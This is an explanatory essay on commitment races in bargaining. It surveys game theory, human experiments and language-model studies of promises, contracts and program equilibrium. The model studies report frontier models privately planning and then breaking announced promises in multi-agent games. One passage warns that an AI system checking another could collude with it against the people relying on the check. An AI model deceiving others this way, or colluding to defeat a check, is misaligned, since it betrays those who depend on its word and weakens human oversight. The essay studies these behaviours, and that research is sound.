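DiGiovanni had already addressed this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A war leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have, but the decision to risk it may still have been rational. In the server example, B accepts a 20 per cent risk of conflict because it expects to do better on average. An agent that has extreme goals, or is very confident that others will back down, may accept a larger risk.

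One proposed solution is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones with a probability that increases with their unfairness. An agent would gain nothing by demanding 90 from someone with this policy. DiGiovanni objects that the policy ends the race only if nearly every powerful agent adopts it or adjusts to those who do. An agent with this policy refuses to lower its own demand under pressure, and others may have committed just as firmly to less fair demands.

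Following the same theory of rational choice is not enough either, because two agents may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or have different experience of earlier opponents. They may also have to commit while they are far from the limit of possible intelligence, where one might expect their reasoning to converge.

Still, DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. More kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one, so extreme demands are riskier. For example, a party that could be sure of 40 by waiting should race to demand 60 only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will wait. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often capable agents will have the beliefs that make racing look worthwhile, and neither side has much direct evidence. In 2019 Kokotajlo was not certain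 that commitment races were a big problem, though a year later he called them one of the most important things to think about.

The most confident reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025), argues that agents face no real time pressure. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent must commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it can decide when to read, so it can think for as long as it likes. If both sides do this, each will choose a moderate demand because it knows the other is also choosing blindly.

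The post also proposes a way to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Suppose both sides commit to taking 51 units. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. They start with 50 each and end up with 47 each. Their demands overlap by 2 units, and they lose 6 in total instead of everything. If both had committed to 60 under the same kind of rule, each would have ended up with 20.

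The post's author soon found two problems. First, to avoid the other side's influence, an agent has to think carefully about bargaining without accidentally imagining the other side too accurately, which may be difficult. The second problem is more serious. Suppose B plans to commit blindly to half but considers an exception: it would accept 10 units from an agent that bound itself to demand 90 before that agent could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside for B, since it prevents a conflict with such an agent and can't have encouraged the demand. But if many agents add exceptions like this, those that commit to extreme demands early, without knowing about the exceptions, will win, and the race may begin again. The author called this a potentially fatal flaw, and in a 2026 comment on DiGiovanni's model still recommended the graded punishments but no longer believed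 the rest of the post.

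## What do people and AI models do when they can commit?

In experiments, people with a binding commitment device have asked for much less than theory predicts selfish players would. Researchers have tested language models mostly on unenforced promises, although a few recent studies also give them binding contracts.

### Twelve euros and a binding minimum

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. The proposer offered a split, and the responder set the smallest share he or she would accept. If the offer fell short, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Everyone played 16 rounds, each with a new partner, in one of three versions of the game.

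In the version without commitment, the proposer made an offer without seeing the responder's minimum. In the second version, the responder first announced a binding minimum. In the third, both players chose binding minimums at the same time and saw each other's choices before the proposer made an offer.

If everyone is selfish, a responder without a device accepts anything, so the proposer takes all 12 euros. A responder who can commit should demand 10, which leaves the proposer with 2 euros, the same as in a deadlock. The outcome should be the same when both can commit, because the proposer has no reason to use the device. Waiting lets the proposer take whatever the responder hasn't demanded, while committing can only cause a clash.

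Responders who could commit demanded about 6.4 euros on average, most often exactly 6, and nobody demanded 10. When proposers could commit too, they did so, and in the final rounds almost everyone in either role demanded 5 or 6.

| | No commitment | Responder commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | 12, 0 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 |
| Proposer's payoff by the end | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
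| Responder's payoff by the end | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Agreement by the end, compared with no commitment | – | +21 points | +26 points |

(The payoffs are separate statistical estimates, so the last column adds up to slightly more than 12.)

Commitment raised responders' payoffs by more than 2 euros without significantly lowering those of proposers, because fewer negotiations failed. Most of the improvement came with practice, as agreement became more common from round to round in both commitment games but not in the ordinary game. According to the published version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), players in the commitment games wasted almost none of the money in the late rounds.

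Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their own tests found no significant difference. When both could commit, proposers earned slightly more over the whole session.

An even split of the 12 euros also favoured the responder. The proposer would get 2 euros without a deal, so agreement added only 10. The Nash bargaining solution would divide those 10 equally, giving the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5. A 6–6 split gives the responder 60 per cent of the gains from agreement. Without commitment, proposers offered about 40 per cent of the total, or 4.8 euros, which is 48 per cent of the gains. The device therefore prevented bargaining failure and moved bargaining power towards the responder, though far less than theory predicts.

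### Why didn't they ask for more?

A dislike of unequal outcomes does not fully explain this behavior. It would explain why responders in the ordinary game often refused small offers. But a responder who commits first is in nearly the same position as a proposer in the ordinary game, since each makes a claim that the other can take or leave, so the same dislike should restrain both to a similar degree. Instead, proposers in the ordinary game claimed more euros than committed responders did, and their claims grew faster with experience. Seven of these proposers kept 10 euros or more for themselves, a total of 39 times.

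Another possibility is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. A proposer who faces a demand for 9 euros loses only 1 euro by refusing, since accepting would leave 3 instead of 2. Such refusals should be fairly common, which makes a demand for 9 risky. This explains the responders' moderation but not the behaviour of the proposers who could commit. If mistakes were the explanation, those proposers should have demanded less than the responders did, or nothing, but they demanded half.

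Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. The first is reciprocity, meaning that people are generous to someone who has left them good options and spiteful to someone who has ruled out an equal outcome. A responder who commits to 6 still leaves the proposer an even split, but a demand for 8 rules it out and makes a refusal more likely. Falk and Kosfeld found a related reaction in an earlier experiment, in which people worked less hard for someone who had restricted their choices.

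The other explanation is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs. In the ordinary game, the proposer can choose among many offers, the responder can only accept or reject, and chance decides who gets which role. Players may feel that this inequality calls for compensation. If both commit to 6, they have the same two options left, to accept the even split or reject it. The students also answered a questionnaire about moral dilemmas, and those who reasoned in terms of equal rights tended to bargain as this explanation predicts. The two explanations make similar predictions here, so the experiment can't easily separate them.

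### Half-hearted commitments and hired negotiators

Responders in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) could choose a weak commitment, unlike the students in Jena. They set both a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. A penalty of 2 euros would not hold a responder to a demand for 6, because accepting 5 would still leave 3. A penalty of 6 or more would make the demand fully credible.

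Fewer than 40 per cent of responders chose a penalty large enough to hold them to their demand, even though doing so was free and profitable. Proposers were more likely to give in to responders who did, and offered them more. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to choose a weaker penalty. Chen and colleagues tested whether responders were leaving themselves room to settle in case they had asked for too much. They told some responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept, and the results made that motive look unlikely.

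People may find it easier to bargain hard through someone else. In an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), which Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, players bargained through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Sending a delegate helped whichever side did it, proposer or responder. But the two sides could not commit at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both hire a tough negotiator.

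### Choosing partners before shares

What people commit to can matter as much as how firmly they commit. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) studied this in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* with 432 students in Valencia, who formed parties of one to three members. A representative of each party negotiated over 100 points, and any group of parties with a majority of the members could divide the points. Each party then split its share equally among its members.

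Suppose three parties have 2, 2 and 1 members. Any two of them make a majority, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as either of the others and can threaten to join a different coalition. A coalition of 2 and 1 might then split 100 points 50–50. But if every member should get the same amount, the larger party should receive 67 points and the smaller one 33.

When representatives could commit only to a full division of the points, the ability to form alternative majorities accounted for 51 to 54 per cent of a party's estimated bargaining power, and size for 37 per cent. Kamm and Siegenthaler then let representatives commit to a coalition during the first minute, before anyone could commit to a division. With this change, the ability to form alternative majorities accounted for 19 per cent and size for 69 per cent.

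In the first round, only 33 per cent of groups committed to a coalition early, but from the seventh round on, all of them did. Partners made these commitments by mutual consent, which greatly changed how they divided the gains. Once partners have bound themselves to each other, neither can threaten to leave, and an equal amount per person becomes the natural settlement. Parties with good alternatives gave up that threat because they didn't want to be left out of the winning coalition.

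### Models that break their word

Language models may not share these habits. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, including games about overfishing a lake and contributing to a common fund. Each model learned what it and the other players had publicly announced, then privately chose what to do. On average the models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B, 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

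These figures are easy to misread because the experimenters made up the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had never chosen to make, and the instructions told them to maximise their own payout. Some of the breaches were also harmless. The models took 73 per cent of their opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, but only 38 per cent of their opportunities to gain at the group's expense. Most models usually gave reasons that didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

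In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for 10 rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose one. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but broke it 62 per cent of the time when someone had to volunteer to bear a cost. GPT-5.2's rate was 15 per cent in the effort game and 97 per cent in a game about sharing a restaurant bill. Llama 4 Maverick's ranged from 10 to almost 99 per cent.

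Where broken promises were most common, the models had already described the breach in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. Their behaviour could also change quickly. In the restaurant game, Claude broke its word every time in the first round and only 6 per cent of the time in the second.

The restaurant game also shows that a broken promise isn't always an attempt to exploit someone. Five diners split the bill equally. If all order cheap dishes, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order expensive ones, each gets 2. A single diner who orders an expensive dish while the rest order cheap ones gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. When five Llamas played together, they usually announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and earned almost 3 each. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke their word about as often but ordered expensive dishes, and earned 2 each.

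Mixing models exposed a different problem. When the others announced that they would order cheaply, Llama tended to treat this as a commitment and do the same, while GPT and Claude ordered expensive dishes anyway. A single Llama that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPTs, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claudes, which earned 2.62 each. Llama did even worse when it announced last.

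GPT and Claude learned to be honest with each other. At first they announced cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones, and within a few rounds they were announcing the expensive dishes truthfully. Their trust in each other rose, but they still earned 2 each, because a believable announcement helps only if the announced action is good for the other player, and both were still ordering expensive dishes.

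Both studies tested what models do with promises they can break without penalty, and neither gave the models a commitment device. The results are a reason to want enforcement, but they don't show how models would use it.

### When the contract binds

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement with six models playing four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one arrangement, the models proposed contracts that required payments between players depending on what each did, then voted for one. In another, they chose a mediator that would act for any player who handed over the decision, and everyone could read the mediator's plan in advance. The paper compared these devices with repeated play and with records of past behaviour.

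| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Detailed records of past behaviour, changing partners | 23% |
| Simpler records, changing partners | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Binding contract | 80% |

In theory, the mediator, the contract, repeated play and detailed records can each sustain full cooperation, so the differences in cooperation reflect how well the models used them. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, cooperation under contracts and mediators became almost complete.

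A contract can restore cooperation and still give the better negotiator more than an even share. On a scale where 100 is each player's payoff under full cooperation, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 under contracts when it answered without extended reasoning, and GPT-4o averaged 45. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that didn't cooperate. No model averaged more than 87 with a mediator, which could coordinate actions but not move money between players.

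A second test gave a weaker party more protection. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares. Players use up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square, and each starts without some of the chips it may need. They can agree to give up chips for each other's moves, but without a contract either can later refuse. Six models broke 32 per cent of these deals on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

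Wyse and colleagues then let the models negotiate a contract that a program carried out. Joint earnings rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the weaker player earned 68 per cent more than without a contract, and the stronger player's earnings didn't change significantly. The stronger players seem to have missed chances to demand more. About half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares.

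The same models that split the squares evenly sometimes agreed to very uneven payments when the contract instead let them promise each other points for reaching the goal. On the unequal boards, only one player received any points in 39 per cent of these contracts. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands in these negotiations secured an average of 7.4 points more than they gave.

Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted, sometimes left players worse off than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded one and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the players relied on them too much and stopped making the further trades they needed.

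### Reading the other side's code

An AI agent can also commit by handing its decision to a program that others can read. Early attempts went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the three best programs ignored that code and played at random.

Language models are much better readers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless ones. Its error rate is slightly higher than that of the noisier signals in Huck and Müller's experiment, where most leaders still learned to use their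 first-mover advantage. But the errors in that experiment were random, whereas a programmer can write code to mislead its reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Each copy could study its opponent's last program before writing the next. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not clearly outscore them. The honest copies lost some payoff to exploitation, but not much.

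In a simulation where the more successful types spread, the result depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive programs could sustain itself. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, plain payoff maximisers displaced both. Every copy was bound to its program for only 10 moves, after which it could rewrite it.

In Glass's tournament, a language model interpreted strategies written in plain English instead of code. Each strategy read the other player's strategy, then decided whether to share a sum equally or keep it all. The winner of the nine strategies shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategies that always shared or always kept everything came last. The payoffs favoured this result, since receiving a share once made up for sharing about five times. Glass also wrote the rules the strategies followed,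 so the tournament shows which strategies do well when others can read them, not which ones a model would choose.

### Would other bargainers show the same restraint?

The responders in Jena had a practical reason to make moderate demands, because proposers might refuse out of spite. A proposer who refuses a demand for 8 euros gives up only 2 euros to punish the responder. Demanding the same share would be much safer if refusing cost the proposer 2 million euros, or if the proposer cared only about its own payoff. A responder who would ask a fellow student for half might therefore demand nearly everything from one of Kokotajlo's "cowards".

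Some evidence suggests that language models are closer to this purely calculating opponent. Tewolde and colleagues sorted the models' reasons for their decisions into 15 types and found that aversion to inequality and respect for social norms almost never appeared. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its agents played closer to game theory's predictions than people do. It also describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models chose enforceable contracts where people often relied on trust, and models with stronger reasoning favored contracts even more.

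But most of these experiments told the models to maximise their own points, so the results may reflect obedience more than character. Wyse and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74 per cent of the contracts it negotiated, while the other models did so in 39 per cent. A model might well propose an even split because it is a familiar way to reach agreement, yet be unwilling to give up anything to punish an uneven one. An opponent that discovered this unwillingness would have no reason to moderate its demands.

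The even split was also unusually easy to find in the laboratory, because both students saw the same 12 euros and valued them in the same way. It was less obvious for Kamm and Siegenthaler's parties, who had to choose between equal shares for each party and equal shares for each person. Two AI systems bargaining over computing power or territory might disagree about what they were dividing. The students also had 16 rounds to settle on a convention, while AI systems that meet only once would have to coordinate on their first try.

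None of these studies let a language model make a binding take-it-or-leave-it demand, as the responders could. The contracts needed the other players' support, and the programs played cooperation games in which players did not make competing demands for shares of a sum. A direct test would repeat the Jena experiment with models in both roles and vary the stakes, the instructions and whether an even split is available.

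## Do conditional commitments remove the first mover's advantage?

The contracts that helped language models cooperate were conditional, since what each player paid depended on what the others did. Conditional commitments seem to avoid the race to commit first, because they let a party offer to cooperate without being exploited by a partner who won't.

Suppose A and B can each either take $1 or give the other $3, and each cares only about its own money. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

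| | B gives | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | A $3, B $3 | A $0, B $4 |
| A takes | A $4, B $0 | A $1, B $1 |

Taking earns a party $1 more than giving, whatever the other does, so both take and get $1 each. If A unconditionally commits to giving, B still takes, and A gets nothing. But suppose each party can bind itself to the rule "give if the other party is bound by this same rule, and otherwise take". If both adopt it, both give and get $3 each. If B adopts anything else instead, A takes and B gets at most $1, so neither party gains by abandoning the rule.

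### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this kind of rule in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The paper's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and otherwise defects. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only their own.

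A conditional commitment has to depend on the other party's commitment instead of its action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. To avoid such contradictions, the paper uses commitment devices that respond to the device the other party has chosen. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Both spouses can safely hire a flexible lawyer, because neither would gain by switching to a tough one.

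### What the folk theorem guarantees

A player's *guaranteed minimum* is the most it can secure when the other players try to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is $1. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least this minimum. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other programs match it. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to the minimum. Game theorists call this a folk theorem because it resembles the older result about repeated games, but here the players meet only once.

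Kalai and colleagues extended the result to outcomes that need a shared lottery. Suppose two parties want something they can't divide. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that party gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. When the parties randomise separately, the best equal result is about 3.1 each on average, but if a coin toss decides who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

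A and B can run this lottery without a trusted third party. Each submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope, and their contract gives the prize to A if the numbers match and to B if they differ. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other submits. The contract also solves Powell's problem that the loser may fight anyway, because it binds both parties before either knows who has won.

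In this model, each party can play the original game without using a commitment device. If one does, the other party's device can't detect which action the uncommitted party will choose.

### Surviving an extra space

Programs that compare texts are fragile. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Two programmers working separately are unlikely to write exactly the same text.

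One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they search long enough for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that when a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) turned the theory of such programs into proofs that a computer can check.

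Proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible, however. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program that only has to run its opponent. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average, when one cooperates outright and all the earlier ones copy it. An opponent that always takes the $1 gets an average of $1.15, because the program still gives 5 per cent of the time, but it could have had $3 by cooperating.

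With three players, this method may never finish, because each simulation can start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that the simulations stop together. Their programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their guaranteed minimum. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

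AI agents may often know something about each other without being able to read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information allowed more cooperation and made cooperation more likely to spread. They consider this a danger when one AI system is supposed to check another, since the two could cooperate against the people relying on the check.

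### Revealing a secret on conditions

Conditional commitments can also help when the parties have private information, which an ordinary binding promise does not remove. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. The first country therefore refuses the inspection, and if its army is strong, the two may fight a war that both would rather have avoided.

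In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, a party reveals its secret only if the other is bound to use it in an agreed way. In the earlier two-period example, the rising side did not know whether war would cost its opponent 10 or 30 units, and it risked war by making a low offer. Suppose the opponent instead agrees to an inspection on condition that the rising side is bound to keep the peace and to pay 151 units if war would cost the opponent 10 units and 131 if it would cost 30.

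| | Low offer | Conditional inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent with high costs gets | 130 | 131 |
| Opponent with low costs gets | 150 (by fighting) | 151 |
| Rising side's average | 62 | 65 |
| Chance of war | 20% | 0% |

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. Conditional disclosure can sustain any efficient outcome if each party, knowing its own secret, expects to get at least as much as it could if the others punished it. The parties must be able to verify what they are told, so that the opponent can't claim low costs when its costs are high.

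DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed programs that work this way, building on Oesterheld's. If the programs cooperate outright 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. A harder problem is that anyone who reads a program may also find the secrets stored in it. They suggested that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only the agreed results. They acknowledged in 2023 that no human institution or AI system was transparent enough to meet their assumptions.

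### Too many stable deals

The folk theorem shows that a good agreement can be stable, but not which agreement the parties will reach. In the 100-unit game, each party's guaranteed minimum is zero because the other can demand everything, so conditional commitments can sustain any division. For a 90–10 split, A commits to take 90 if B is bound to the matching rule and to demand all 100 if not. B then gets 10 by accepting the matching rule and nothing otherwise. A 50–50 split is stable for the same reason, and so is an agreement in which each party takes 20 and the other 60 units are wasted.

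A better disagreement outcome narrows the range of stable divisions. If deadlock leads to a fight worth 40 units to each party, the stable divisions run from 60–40 to 40–60, and the theorem doesn't determine who gets the remaining 20 units.

Even the prisoner's dilemma has unequal solutions. Two programs could specify that A always gives and B gives half the time. A would average $1.50 and B $3.50, and neither would gain by leaving the arrangement, because whichever one left would get at most $1.

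Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which the buyer and the seller each choose a contract from a large pile, and the sale goes through only if they sign the same one. They expect people who can talk beforehand to sign the same contract fairly often. But A and B may each want a different contract. If A signs one that gives A 60 units and B signs one that gives B 60, both get nothing, even though each has offered to cooperate on its own terms. The parties are still competing, but over who writes the condition instead of who makes the first demand.

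### The cost of promising to yield

A more accommodating condition can prevent such clashes, but B can exploit it if B learns about it before choosing its own demand. Suppose A demands 60 but will yield if B is bound to an incompatible demand. If B has already committed to 60, A accepts 40 and they avoid a conflict. But if B learns A's rule first, B can bind itself to 90, and A must then accept 10.

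A may therefore prefer an unconditional demand, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes in its example of two AI systems that each demand 60 per cent.

| | A's demand for 60 is unconditional | A yields to any incompatible demand |
|---|---|---|
| B knows A's rule before choosing | A 60, B 40 | A 10, B 90 |
| B has already committed to 60 without knowing A's rule | A 0, B 0 | A 40, B 60 |

A does better with the unconditional demand if it thinks B is more than 44 per cent likely to know A's rule before choosing. At 60 per cent, A can expect 36 units from the unconditional demand and 22 from the promise to yield. A therefore chooses the demand, even though it carries a 40 per cent risk of conflict that the promise would remove.

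A could promise to yield only to demands of 60 or less. B would then demand 60 if it knew the rule, so A would get 40 in both rows of the table. That is better for A than the unconditional demand unless A is more than two thirds sure that B will know its rule. But the limited promise doesn't prevent a conflict if B has already committed to 70.

Ideally, A would yield only if B had chosen its demand without considering A's promise. This would protect A from exploitation, but A would have to verify what B knew. B might also have predicted the promise without reading it, as in Kokotajlo's example of an agent that runs a copy of another's program. *Renegotiation programs* instead keep the original demands and are meant only to make the resulting conflict less destructive.

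If both parties promise to yield, their rules need a way to decide which one yields. Otherwise A's demand depends on whether B's is firm and B's depends on whether A's is firm, which puts them in the same position as the two shops that promised to undercut each other.

### Who writes the condition?

When the parties submit their programs at the same time, neither can design its program around the other's actual choice, so there is no first mover. The folk theorem applies, so many ways of dividing the gains can be equilibria, and the main danger is that the parties write programs that require different ones.

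A party that can show its rule to the other before the other chooses can gain a larger advantage by making its commitment conditional. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives an example in which A chooses top or bottom and B chooses left or right.

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses top | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |
| A chooses bottom | A 1, B 3 | A 3, B 1 |

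Without commitments, B chooses left because it is better for B whatever A does, so A chooses top and both get 2. B can't improve on this with an unconditional commitment, since committing to right would lead A to choose bottom and leave B with 1. But B can commit to choosing right if A chooses top, and left if A chooses bottom. A then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it chooses bottom, and B gets 3. There was no conflict to prevent, so the commitment's only effect is to move one unit of payoff from A to B.

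In general, the leader picks the outcome it likes best, promises to do its part if the follower complies, and threatens the follower with the worst available response to anything else. If the follower would still rather defy the threat, the leader tries its next-best outcome. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games with conditional commitments of this kind, a player never does worse by committing first than by committing second.

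With an unconditional commitment, the leader can earn less than its rival, as in the earlier example where the leading shop earned 32.1 and its rival 33.2. Suppose the leader instead commits to charging 6 if its rival charges 7.50, and to giving its goods away otherwise. The rival earns 22.5 by complying and at most 18 by refusing, so it complies, and the leader earns 45, twice as much as the rival.

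Having its own commitment device doesn't necessarily help the follower. In the *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium* of the unpaid-work example, the follower, A, could also commit but kept only 1 of the 70 units.

Conditional commitments made one after another can still prevent waste, though the outcome may give one party nearly everything. Harrenstein and colleagues show that the leader's best options always include an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In *Sequential commitment games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017) found a related result for two-player games in which the players can voluntarily commit to actions at different points in the game. If they make these commitments in a suitable order, the outcome is always efficient, provided neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes.

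If a party would otherwise have to move second, a conditional commitment protects it if the other party learns of the condition in time. Suppose B is bound to take 50 if A takes 50 and to demand all 100 otherwise. If A knows this before it commits, its best option is to take 50. If A has already committed to 70 without knowing B's rule, the rule leaves both with nothing. And if B waits to see A's demand before writing its rule, its best option is to accept 30. So B has to adopt its protective rule before it knows what A has done, which is the same pressure that drives a commitment race. By committing that early, B could also write a rule that gives it 70.

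With three parties, committing later can be better, and an outsider's early commitment can protect the follower, as C's does for B in Landis and Schwartzbach's example. With only two parties, someone could keep both programs sealed until both have submitted them. Neither could then commit first, but each would still have to guess which division the other had written into its rule.

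## Does it help if commitments can be revised?

A condition protects a party only if the party thinks of it before committing. In a commitment race, both sides bind themselves while they still know little, so each may later want to change its mind. A *revisable commitment* makes that possible. It might let a party back down if it accepts a penalty, lapse by chance, include a waiting period in which either party can withdraw, or end if both parties agree to release each other.

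### Paying to back down

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) models parties that each commit to a share and can later revoke the commitment at a cost. If the shares add up to more than is available, the Nash bargaining solution determines a compromise that takes these costs into account. The model has only one equilibrium, in which a party's share is larger the more it would lose by retreating one unit further.

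Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces the compromise with a choice. When two demands are incompatible, each party either sticks to its own or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, they get nothing. A party that accepts loses more the further it has to move from its original demand.

Suppose retreating carries a penalty of 1 unit for every unit conceded, and A demands 90 of the 100 units. If B demands 40, the demands exceed the total by 30. If A retreats, it gets the remaining 60 minus a penalty of 30, which is better than deadlock. If B retreats, it gets only 10 minus the same penalty, so B would rather have no deal. A therefore has to give in, because its demand for 90 left B too little to make retreating worthwhile.

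A is safer demanding 60, because B now has 40 to fall back on. If B demands 55, B would get 40 − 15 = 25 by retreating and A would get 45 − 15 = 30. Both would rather retreat than face deadlock, so B can't count on A giving in. To rule out its own retreat, B would have to demand more than 80, but then A would also prefer deadlock. A moderate demand thus weakens the other side's ability to hold firm. It had no such effect in Ellingsen and Miettinen's earlier model, so both parties claimed everything and fought with probability q².

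If a retreat costs A k units and B m units for each unit conceded, the stable divisions (x for A, y for B) are those for which

m/(1 + k) ≤ y/x ≤ (1 + m)/k.

| A's cost per unit conceded | B's cost per unit conceded | A's possible shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 47.6 to 52.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 73.2 to 75.6 |

A gains when its own cost of retreating rises and B's stays the same. When both costs rise in proportion, the range narrows, and in the limit the parties divide the units in the ratio of their costs, so a party whose retreat would cost three times as much as the other's gets three quarters of the units.

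Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends this to parties who can make new demands after a deadlock. Accepting the other's offer during a round is costly, but starting the next round with a lower demand is free. If the negotiators know each other well enough to avoid plans that would leave both worse off, they agree at once. As the costs of retreat grow without limit, their shares approach

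x/y = (k/m) × (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A),

where δ_A and δ_B measure how much of a deal's value each party keeps after a round of delay. With equal costs of retreat, a party that loses 5 per cent per round gets twice as much as one that loses 10 per cent.

This is a version of the *Kalai* or *proportional solution*, which always divides the gains in a fixed ratio. (It differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.) Suppose two equally patient parties with equal costs of retreat share 100 chips, and each can cash in a chip for $1. Each gets 50 chips. If A can instead cash in each chip for $3, the Kalai solution gives A 25 chips and B 75, so both receive $75. The Nash solution would still split the chips 50–50, giving A $150 and B $50. In Dutta's model, a retreat still costs each party the same per chip, but A now has more to lose from deadlock and is therefore more willing to give way.

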